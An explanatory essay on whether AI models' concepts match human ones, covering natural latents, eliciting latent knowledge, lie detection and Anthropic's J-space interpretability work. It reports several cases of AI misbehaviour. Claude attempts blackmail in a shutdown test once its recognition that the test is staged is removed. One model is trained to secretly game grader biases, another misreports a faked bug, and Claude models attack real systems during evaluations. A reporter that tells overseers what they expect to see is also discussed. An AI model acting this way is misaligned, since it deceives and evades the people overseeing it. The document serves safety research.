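Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic problem. Measures such as CKA compare patterns of similarity, but they don't establish what any internal state stands for. In an example they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a state becomes active when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could stand for "dog", with the horse as a mistake, or it could stand for "dog or badly lit horse". Two models that both have this state agree perfectly on either reading, but a person who labelled it "dog" would not expect it to become active for a badly lit horse.

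Many philosophers would decide what the state stands for by looking at its function. If it later helps determine whether the system throws a stick, for instance, it probably stands for a dog. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how a network uses its internal states, as researchers did with the networks that add. They mainly criticize the claim that models are uncovering the structure of reality, and they accept that similarity measures are useful for comparing models.

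### Comparing language models with people

Language models agree well with people about which colours are similar. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colours in models trained only on text closely match how different the colours look to people. Huh and colleagues repeated the experiment, then worked out similarities from how often colours occur together in the CIFAR-10 pictures, without using any words, and got roughly the same arrangement. People who could see colours wrote the text, so the language models may have picked up human colour perception from it. That explanation doesn't work as well for the pictures, which suggests that part of the human arrangement reflects how colours occur in the world.

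The results for everyday categories are more mixed. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with people, using classic psychological studies of how people sort things into categories such as "bird" and "furniture". A category saves effort because it lets us treat many different things alike, but it also loses detail. Someone who knows only that an animal is a bird can guess that it flies, but will be wrong if it is a penguin. Shani and colleagues used information theory to measure how models and people balance saving effort against keeping detail.

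They found that the models' categories broadly matched human ones. But the models were worse at finer distinctions within a category, such as people's judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models also compressed information more aggressively, and their categories were more efficient than people's by the study's measure. But people use categories to act, explain and adapt to new situations, and the detail that makes theirs less efficient by this measure may be useful for those purposes. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern between image and language models, which agreed more on broad categories than on what lies within them.

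Language models represent some fairly subtle human distinctions, such as the one between improbable events, like cleaning a window with a toothbrush, and impossible ones, like cleaning it with a shadow. Both kinds may be rare in a model's training text. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Lepori and colleagues found directions in language models' internal activity that separate improbable events from impossible ones with about 85% accuracy. Events that people disagreed about also tended to be less clearly separated in the models.

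The models resemble people even where people are unsure, which is closer agreement than a right-or-wrong test could show. But as with any probe, the accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses the distinction when it writes.

Understanding a sentence also requires knowing who did what to whom. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a system that recorded only which words occur could not tell them apart. In autumn 2026, researchers from Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft reported that language models bind words to their roles in a sentence. People do this too, but the task may require it, since a model predicting which animal ran up a tree will do badly if it doesn't track which one was being chased.

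## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

Measurements of agreement show how far today's systems share concepts, but not that they had to agree or that a much more capable system would. Quine gave a general reason for doubt in 1975, when he argued that two theories can make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe and still describe the world in very different terms. If he was right, an AI system could predict the world as well as we do with concepts that don't match ours at all.

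In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which could hardly work unless babies already divided up the world much as adults do. They looked for conditions that guarantee that one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, however different the two minds are.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of a proposal that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of something complicated that keeps whatever matters for predicting things far away from it. For example, a gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you only need to know the gear's angle.

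Chaos helps explain why such short summaries exist. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, even a slight uncertainty about where they started soon grows until nobody can predict where any of them will be. Much later, an observer can still know only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, because these stay the same.

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. One is that most physical systems have a good abstraction, or short summary. Another is that most learners find these abstractions, whatever the learners' design. A third is that these abstractions are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Some people also hope that human values are natural abstractions. Wentworth's 2021 proposal argues only that the things we care about are good candidates, because we care about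 things like trees, cars and other people rather than the exact state of every particle. But a system could have our concept of a person without having our concept of a good life for a person.

Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, which nobody yet had the tools to test. A later review, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), formally proved several of the theory's results but criticised the theory's progress and relevance to alignment.

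### The natural latents theorem

The theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same world. Their models contain latent variables, which are quantities they never observe but use to explain what they do observe. If Alice rolls a loaded die many times, the rolls are observations and the die's bias is a latent variable. Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but their latent variables may differ. Alice wants to be sure she could calculate her latent variable from Bob's, whatever his is.

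Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions. Mediation means that a latent variable Λ explains the whole connection between the observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, once Alice knows the die's bias, the first hundred rolls tell her nothing more about the next hundred. Both agents' latent variables have to meet this condition. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

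Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in a photograph of it, because any small patch of the frame shows the colour. A natural latent is a latent variable that is redundant in this way and also makes the parts of the data independent of each other once its value is known.

Suppose Alice and Bob look at two patches of a bicycle frame that is either red or blue. Each patch is also light or dark at random, independently of the other. Alice's latent variable is the colour. It is natural, because either patch reveals it, and once she knows it, one patch gives no clue to whether the other is light or dark. Bob has no words for red and blue. He has four words of his own for the look of the left patch:

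| Bob's word | Left patch | Alice's word |
|---|---|---|
| ba | Light red | Red |
| bi | Dark red | Red |
| da | Light blue | Blue |
| di | Dark blue | Blue |

Bob's latent variable also mediates, because once he knows exactly how the left patch looks, he can't learn anything more about the right one by looking at the left one again. Alice can use the table to calculate her word from his, but Bob can't calculate his from hers, because "red" could be either "ba" or "bi".

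Alice's success follows from a general theorem. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent variable that mediates determines any latent variable that is redundant. Both patches contain the colour, and Bob's latent variable must account for everything the patches have in common, so it must contain the colour too. Suppose Bob's word left the colour open. Given that word, the left patch could be red or blue, and so could the right. Mediation makes the patches independent once Bob's word is known, so the left patch would sometimes be red while the right one was blue. But the patches always have the same colour, so Bob's word must determine it.

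The theorem also holds in the other direction, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent variable is natural. Bob can use either the left patch, as he does in the table, or the right patch as his latent variable. To be sure of a translation in both cases, Alice must be able to calculate her latent variable from either patch alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents' latent variables are natural, each agent can calculate the other's, so they have the same concept under different names.

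Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples. When a gas in a closed container has settled down, each of two well-separated parts gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates nearly match. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing about the movements of the molecules in one part from those in the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent. If alien physicists could predict the same gas and explain how its parts are connected, we could calculate the temperature from their concepts, even if they had no word for it.

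"Very nearly" is good enough, because the theorem allows for errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂ bits, the latent variable that mediates determines the redundant one to within

ε₁ + 2ε₂

In their worked example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The coin's bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, so ε₁ is zero. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same majority, but a nearly fair coin can give more heads in one and more tails in the other. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. A rough estimate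 gives a similar figure. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%.

The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority. Someone who thinks only in majorities could nearly always work out the majority from the model of someone who thinks in biases.

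### Limits of the theorem

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose mornings and evenings are each wet half the time and match on 80% of days. We can't infer anything about one from the other with certainty, so the only exactly redundant latent variable is a constant, which can't explain why mornings and evenings usually match. If Alice used the morning's weather as her latent variable, knowing the evening's weather would still leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, out of a possible 1. If Bob used the evening's weather as his, Alice would have no reliable way to translate between the two.

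Alice and Bob also have to divide their observations the same way. Colour is a natural latent between two patches of a photograph, but another system might divide the photograph into coarse and fine patterns that each spread over the whole picture. The theorem doesn't apply to Alice and this system unless they can find a division that suits both. Wentworth and Lorell assume that agents can find one.

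Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. The translation might be very long, and Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their words refer to which latent variables. The theorem also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two observations, so a system with limited room for information will tend to use it. It also contains everything the two observations have in common, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on either one.

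The theorem does not show that what people want is a natural latent. For a woman's wishes to qualify, an observer would have to be able to work them out from either of two separate bodies of evidence, such as her actions last year and her actions this year. That seems plausible for her taste in coffee. But her actions in either year may not reveal what she would want in a situation she has never faced, and a powerful system acting on her behalf could put her in many such situations.

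### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, arises because Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI system's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and isn't built from the concepts people use.

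If that is right, Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate. Nobody could give a powerful system human values, or even get it to follow instructions faithfully, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If it aimed to keep humans around, it would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted equally well and used fewer resources. In a milder version, a faithful translation exists but is so long that developers would need extreme precision to build it into the system. But if the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a fairly short translation, and the technical approaches to alignment might work. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's side about a 10–20% chance of being right.

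Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less sweeping. He expects an AI system's concepts to match ours to some degree where they serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons. He expects a poorer match for concepts about what one can do with things. He expects much larger differences for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". A system that never experiences effort might not have this concept, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it.

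He also doubts that training can reliably direct a system towards a chosen goal, even if the system has a concept that matches the goal. He guesses that this doubt accounts for more of the disagreement. Wentworth replied that he shares it, and that he hopes instead to use other techniques, such as finding the part of a system that searches for ways to reach a goal and giving it a new goal.

The theorem is least helpful for the concepts that Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about most, such as "easy to understand". Even Yudkowsky expects some overlap in concepts about the natural world, such as temperature and electrons. Translating "easy to understand" depends on whether its boundaries show up in anything that another kind of mind can observe, and perhaps they do. One commenter argued that he could learn to predict what an alien species finds easy to understand without reflecting on his own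 mind. A system might similarly learn what people find easy from the books they finish and the ones they abandon. Another commenter expected any system that predicts people well to represent their values, because values help explain what people do, but saw little reason to expect the system to adopt those values.

### The diamond in the vault

Even a short translation is useful only if people can get the system to provide it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the difficulty with an AI system that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. The system considers many possible plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond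 and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look equally good in both cases.

To predict this video correctly, the system has to take the picture in front of the camera into account, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone. To get at that knowledge, Christiano and colleagues imagine training a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the system's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the right answers for training in situations simple enough for them to be sure.

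This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the world into human concepts. For example, if the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the room. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

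| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label the quiet night and the open theft, and the two reporters give the same answers in those cases. Neither makes errors in training, just as the adding program and the remainder program make none on small sums, so the training data give no reason to prefer the translator. Adding hidden thefts to the data could make matters worse, because people who had only the video would label them "yes", and the simulator would match these wrong labels better than the translator would.

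Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, stage a hidden theft and record what really happened. With those labels, the translator would do better than a simulator of an ordinary viewer, but no better than a simulator of an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The ideal viewer would still miss a theft that relied on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training might produce useful concepts faster than anyone could explain them. In the worst case, the model that predicts best might have no part that corresponds to a diamond.

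Christiano and colleagues also looked for penalties that would make training favour the translator. One idea was to penalise complexity, since the simulator has to contain a model of how people think. But as the AI system's own model of the world grows, the translator may have to become more complicated while the simulator stays the same size, so the simulator could end up simpler. Penalising long computations looked more promising, because the translator can reuse work the system has already done, whereas the simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning. They could still describe situations where this fails, but left it open as a direction for research.

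They count a method as failing if they can describe even one plausible case, however unlikely, in which it doesn't work. They chose this standard because they wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. A method that fails this standard might still do well on real systems.

The natural latents theorem doesn't solve the problem of the diamond. Suppose the video is one of the two observations. If the diamond's presence were a natural latent, anyone could work it out from the video alone, but nobody can do that when a theft is hidden. Allowing for small errors doesn't help, because the theorem averages errors over all situations. If hidden thefts happen one time in a thousand and the video is otherwise accurate, the video leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, less than in Carol's example, yet someone who trusts the video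 will still be wrong about every hidden theft.

### Attempts to get at what models know

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Christiano and colleagues worked, held a contest for new ideas in early 2022. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The center gave prizes to ideas that survived the counterexamples it had already published, then described new counterexamples to those ideas.

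One prize-winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives much the same answers on every attempt, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". To apply the penalty, the developers need a way to tell that two situations are similar, and the obvious way is to compare the system's internal activity. But if the system stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes its activity only slightly, even when it means a big change in the world, and the penalty would then penalise the direct translator.

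In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this kind of difficulty. They prove that no training method based on feedback can be certain to produce an honest system if it depends only on the system's behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Neither the system nor its developers can observe sunshine directly, so the developers judge answers about sunshine by what they infer from the measurements. If their inferences are right on every training day, a system that reports its own best guess and a system that predicts the developers' verdict could receive identical feedback. The two may give different answers later, on a day when the system can tell from the measurements that the sun is shining and the developers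 can't.

The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, since training might happen to favour honest ones. It also doesn't cover methods that use a system's internal activity as well as its behaviour, and there is evidence that this activity contains information they could use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which their internal activity helped predict whether a statement was true even when their output was misleading.

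Burns and colleagues looked for truth in a model's activity by using logical consistency, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method uses no labels, so human labelling mistakes can't mislead it. But according to Dingeto's *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues later questioned whether it finds knowledge or merely the most prominent feature of the text. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make mistakes in certain contexts and could still read the right answers from the models' activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead uses a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal activity.

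Dingeto's own method borrows from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. For multiple-choice questions that a model can answer, Dingeto calculated the average difference between the model's activity for the right option and for the wrong ones. On a new question, the model seems to recognise the option whose activity points furthest in this direction. Dingeto then instructed eight models to hide answers they could otherwise give. The method identified the hidden answers 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% for guessing.

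An intervention suggests that the models use this direction. When Dingeto added it to one model's activity for a wrong option, the model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. A known weakness of the method is that developers could train a model to evade it. Nobody has yet shown that it works on the vault problem. Researchers already knew the answers to all these questions, so the direction could represent either "true" or "what people would mark as correct".

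Models also state falsehoods that no researcher asked for. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models that give false answers about subjects they appear to know. None of the methods it tried removed all the false answers.

Another approach is to train one network to describe a model's internal activity in English and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether such descriptions separate true claims from false ones, using the second network in place of a human reader. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of activity from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a copy with one false claim added or substituted only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and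 the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. Denamganaï attributes this result to training that rewards descriptions for helping to reconstruct the activity, but never for ruling out similar descriptions that are false.

These false claims were about the conversation the model had read, so Denamganaï could check them against the text. Claims about what a model believes or plans are harder to test, because a researcher would first need to know which are true.

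## How much of Claude's processing can be put into words

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, and a second network's descriptions of a model's activity can include false claims that are hard to catch. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a more direct approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for patterns of internal activity that are ready to influence what Claude says, then tested whether Claude also uses them when it says nothing about them. These patterns make up a small part of the activity, but much of Claude's multi-step reasoning depends on them.

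### The Jacobian lens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, W_U, turns this list into a score for every token the model could output next. The Jacobian lens makes such a table for the middle layers, which don't have one.

The researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in a middle layer would change each number in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Mathematicians call this table of effects a Jacobian. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

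J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity in layer ℓ at token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying the activity by J_ℓ estimates its usual effect on the last layer, and W_U turns that into scores:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm step rescales the list of numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word also has its own direction in the layer's activity.

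The averaging matters because a single text can be misleading. Suppose that strengthening a pattern raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten texts, but also raises the score of "Paris" by 4 in one text that asks for a capital. Judged by that text alone, the pattern would seem to represent "Paris". Averaged over all ten texts, the score of "France" rises by 1 and the score of "Paris" by only 0.4.

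The lens often shows words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider". When Claude copies a sentence about a painting after being told to work out 3² − 2 in its head, the lens shows "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few predict the next word, so the researchers focus on the layers in between.

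### A small share of the activity

There are more words than numbers in the list, so a large enough mixture of word directions could reproduce almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each mixture to a few directions, usually 25 at most, and allow no negative amounts. They call the set of these mixtures the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions typically stand out at a time. Together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in the activity than the same number of random directions would.

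Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it has read so far show up in the J-space at any comma. When the list contains only animals, nearly all 80 show up after Claude has read the first few, including animals it has not reached yet. Claude seems to represent the category through many of its members.

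A small share of the variation can still have a large effect. The researchers took 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate concept, such as "spider". They built a pattern for each concept without using the lens, by averaging Claude's activity over other prompts that imply it. They split each pattern into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. Replacing the J-space part with that of another concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response.

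### One swap, several answers

Claude seems to use a shared representation of "France" to answer different kinds of questions about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China". Although the questions still contained the word "France", Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. The intervention was the same each time, so if Claude kept a separate copy of "France" for each kind of question, only one kind of answer should have changed.

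Gurnee and colleagues made similar swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each, but the expected answer came top in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had hardly detected before the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, so Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that the directions for number words don't match. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, however, the lens detected 21, 42 and 49, in that order.

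Other tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish, swapped "Spanish" for "French", and set it several tasks:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
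| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway, when one sentence is French | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was in the J-space during all these tasks, but Claude needed it there only to name the language or answer questions about it. In another experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines all broke at about the same width. This requires tracking each line's length, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When they swapped the forties for the sixties, it answered 65. So Claude can use information that the lens doesn't find until a question calls for it.

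The researchers also removed most of the J-space. At each token they deleted the ten strongest word directions over a range of layers, but kept the direction for any word Claude was about to output. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and found facts in a passage about as well as before. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, its accuracy fell to nearly zero under the heaviest removal. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less if it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

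Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as "automatic" and those that fail as flexible. This distinction is useful for describing the results, but it doesn't yet predict them, because Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't tell in advance which kind a new task will be. They suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks can be done without it.

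The researchers borrow the comparison from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the human brain runs many specialised processes separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once it enters a shared space that all of them can read. Some parts of Claude seem suited to such sharing. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) that best relayed J-space directions, Claude's rate of reporting a concept they had planted in its activity fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

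Other parts of the theory fit less well. In the brain, signals loop back and can keep a thought going, whereas a transformer's signals pass through its layers only once for each token. The researchers also found no clearly separate specialised processes. Claude can look up activity from much earlier in a text, while a person's working memory fades within seconds. These comparisons concern what the J-space does, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

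### Recognising a staged test

The lens is most useful when a model's answer doesn't show something that matters. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut the assistant down that day. The test is meant to tempt Claude into blackmail. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" as Claude read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as Claude read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

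Gurnee and colleagues examined whether Claude's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. Claude wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

The absence of blackmail in 180 runs is less reassuring than it seems, because it depended partly on Claude recognising that the emails were staged, and real emails would not prompt that recognition. As with the models that wrote secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024, the behaviour can change under conditions that ordinary testing doesn't cover. Here the relevant difference is whether a situation looks staged or real, a distinction that people make too.

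In the other 167 runs, Claude still didn't attempt blackmail, and it usually reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. The rate of 13 in 180 isn't an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail a real executive, because removing words like "fake" may have disturbed other judgments that rely on them, and the emails were just as contrived as before.

The test also shows how easily someone could misread the lens. "Leverage" and "blackmail" were in the J-space of a model that never attempted blackmail when left alone. The lens lists words but doesn't show how they fit together, so a model planning a crime and a model rejecting one could give similar readings. It also works less well for ideas that have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions to a model inside other text, shows up as two separate words. And if training had made some harmful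 behaviour automatic, that behaviour might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks did. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one tool for monitoring models and don't claim it is enough.

In one case the lens did reveal an aim that a model had been trained to hide. The model had learned to get high scores from the automatic graders used in training by exploiting their biases, such as a supposed bias toward chocolate in recipes. On ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?", the lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began its answer. It showed neither word for a similar model without the hidden aim.

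If a model reasons with things it is ready to say, changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by interrupting Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asking questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and training it to give thoughtful answers. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, they put it in the position of having faked a software bug and asked it for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score was 0.25 before the training and 0.07 after, on a scale from 0 for admitting the fake to 1 for presenting it as real. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked mainly through the J-space. In a second test, removing such directions undid less of the improvement.

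### Concepts without a human counterpart

Over nine tenths of the variation in Claude's activity lies outside the J-space, but activity there can still represent ideas familiar to people, such as line length. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with features from a sparse autoencoder and found that the features outside it mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping. Even when Claude can easily name a concept, most of the activity pattern for that concept lies outside the J-space.

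Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that some of what goes on inside language models may be stranger than that. They call a representation a xeno-representation if a model uses it and people have no adequate concept for it. Let M be all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H the ones that people can interpret. The xeno-representations are the remainder:

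X = M \ H

This division differs from the one between the J-space and the rest. Something Claude cannot report may still belong to H, because researchers can find and name it. A superhuman ability or an unwelcome goal isn't a xeno-representation if people can understand what it is.

Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions to show that there is room for such things. They count any set of internal states as a property, for instance all the states in which activation along the direction for refusing a request exceeds some threshold. Anyone could in principle list all finite descriptions, from the shortest up. If there are infinitely many states, we can pick a different state for each description and use these pairs to define a new property. It includes the first state exactly when the first description's property leaves that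 state out, and the same rule applies to every other pair. The new property differs from every property on the list, so none of the descriptions picks it out. This is a version of the mathematician Georg Cantor's diagonal argument.

Real computers have finitely many states, but they still have far more properties than short texts could describe. N states have 2ᴺ properties. A layer of 13 neurons that can each only be on or off has 8,192 states, and therefore about 10²⁴⁶⁶ properties. If each character is one of 100 symbols, there are only about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so nearly all of the layer's properties have no description of that length.

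The same argument applies to 13 light switches, and nobody would conclude that they have concepts beyond our grasp. The argument counts ways of sorting states, and nearly all of them are arbitrary. Every property that a real network computes also has a finite description, namely the network's program and weights. That description may be billions of numbers long and unintelligible to a reader, so a network could still use properties that nobody can make sense of. But counting can't show that such properties exist. Pierucci and colleagues grant this, and say that whether trained models use them is an empirical question.

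They suggest looking for three things. First, researchers should be able to find the same internal structure across many inputs. Second, changing it should have specific, repeatable effects on what the model does, unlike random changes of the same size. Third, attempts to say what it stands for should give poor or inconsistent answers while the structure stays stable. To avoid fooling themselves, researchers should look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another.

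The xeno-representations they describe are all hypothetical. One is a feature that would respond to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end and doesn't, a legal exception that changes how a rule applies, and a late step in a program that changes its result. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly fits all four, but the model might be representing something more exact.

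Their best argument is that most studies start from a human concept, such as refusal, truth or sentiment, and then look for it in the network, so it is no surprise that they find human concepts. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether they can label what it finds. The features in chess networks that nobody has managed to name would be a natural place to start looking for non-human concepts.

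The last of the three criteria is the weakest. Something may lack a name only because nobody has thought of the right description yet, so a structure classed as a xeno-representation can later be reclassified as an ordinary concept. The network that adds modulo 113 looked opaque until someone described it with school trigonometry, and grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples.

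Pierucci and colleagues worry that safety tests cover only dangers people already have names for, such as deception and power seeking. They discuss several incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during evaluations that were supposed to be simulated. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making the situation clearer did not reliably stop it, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. The case shows that familiar words like "believes" can be hard to apply to what goes on inside a model, though Pierucci and colleagues don't offer it as an example of a xeno-representation.

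### Are neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argues in an essay published on 15 October 2026 that anyone who looks closely enough can interpret almost the whole network, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026). He had earlier helped establish the opposite view, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

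A famous piece of evidence for that view was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata believes neurons often start by responding to one thing and extend to related cases during training. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but no person would have grouped "iy" with "do it yourself", so this is a mild case of a concept people don't have but can easily follow once someone explains it.

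Cammarata also sampled neurons in language models. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a real contribution but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. One difference is that the 90% comes from another model.

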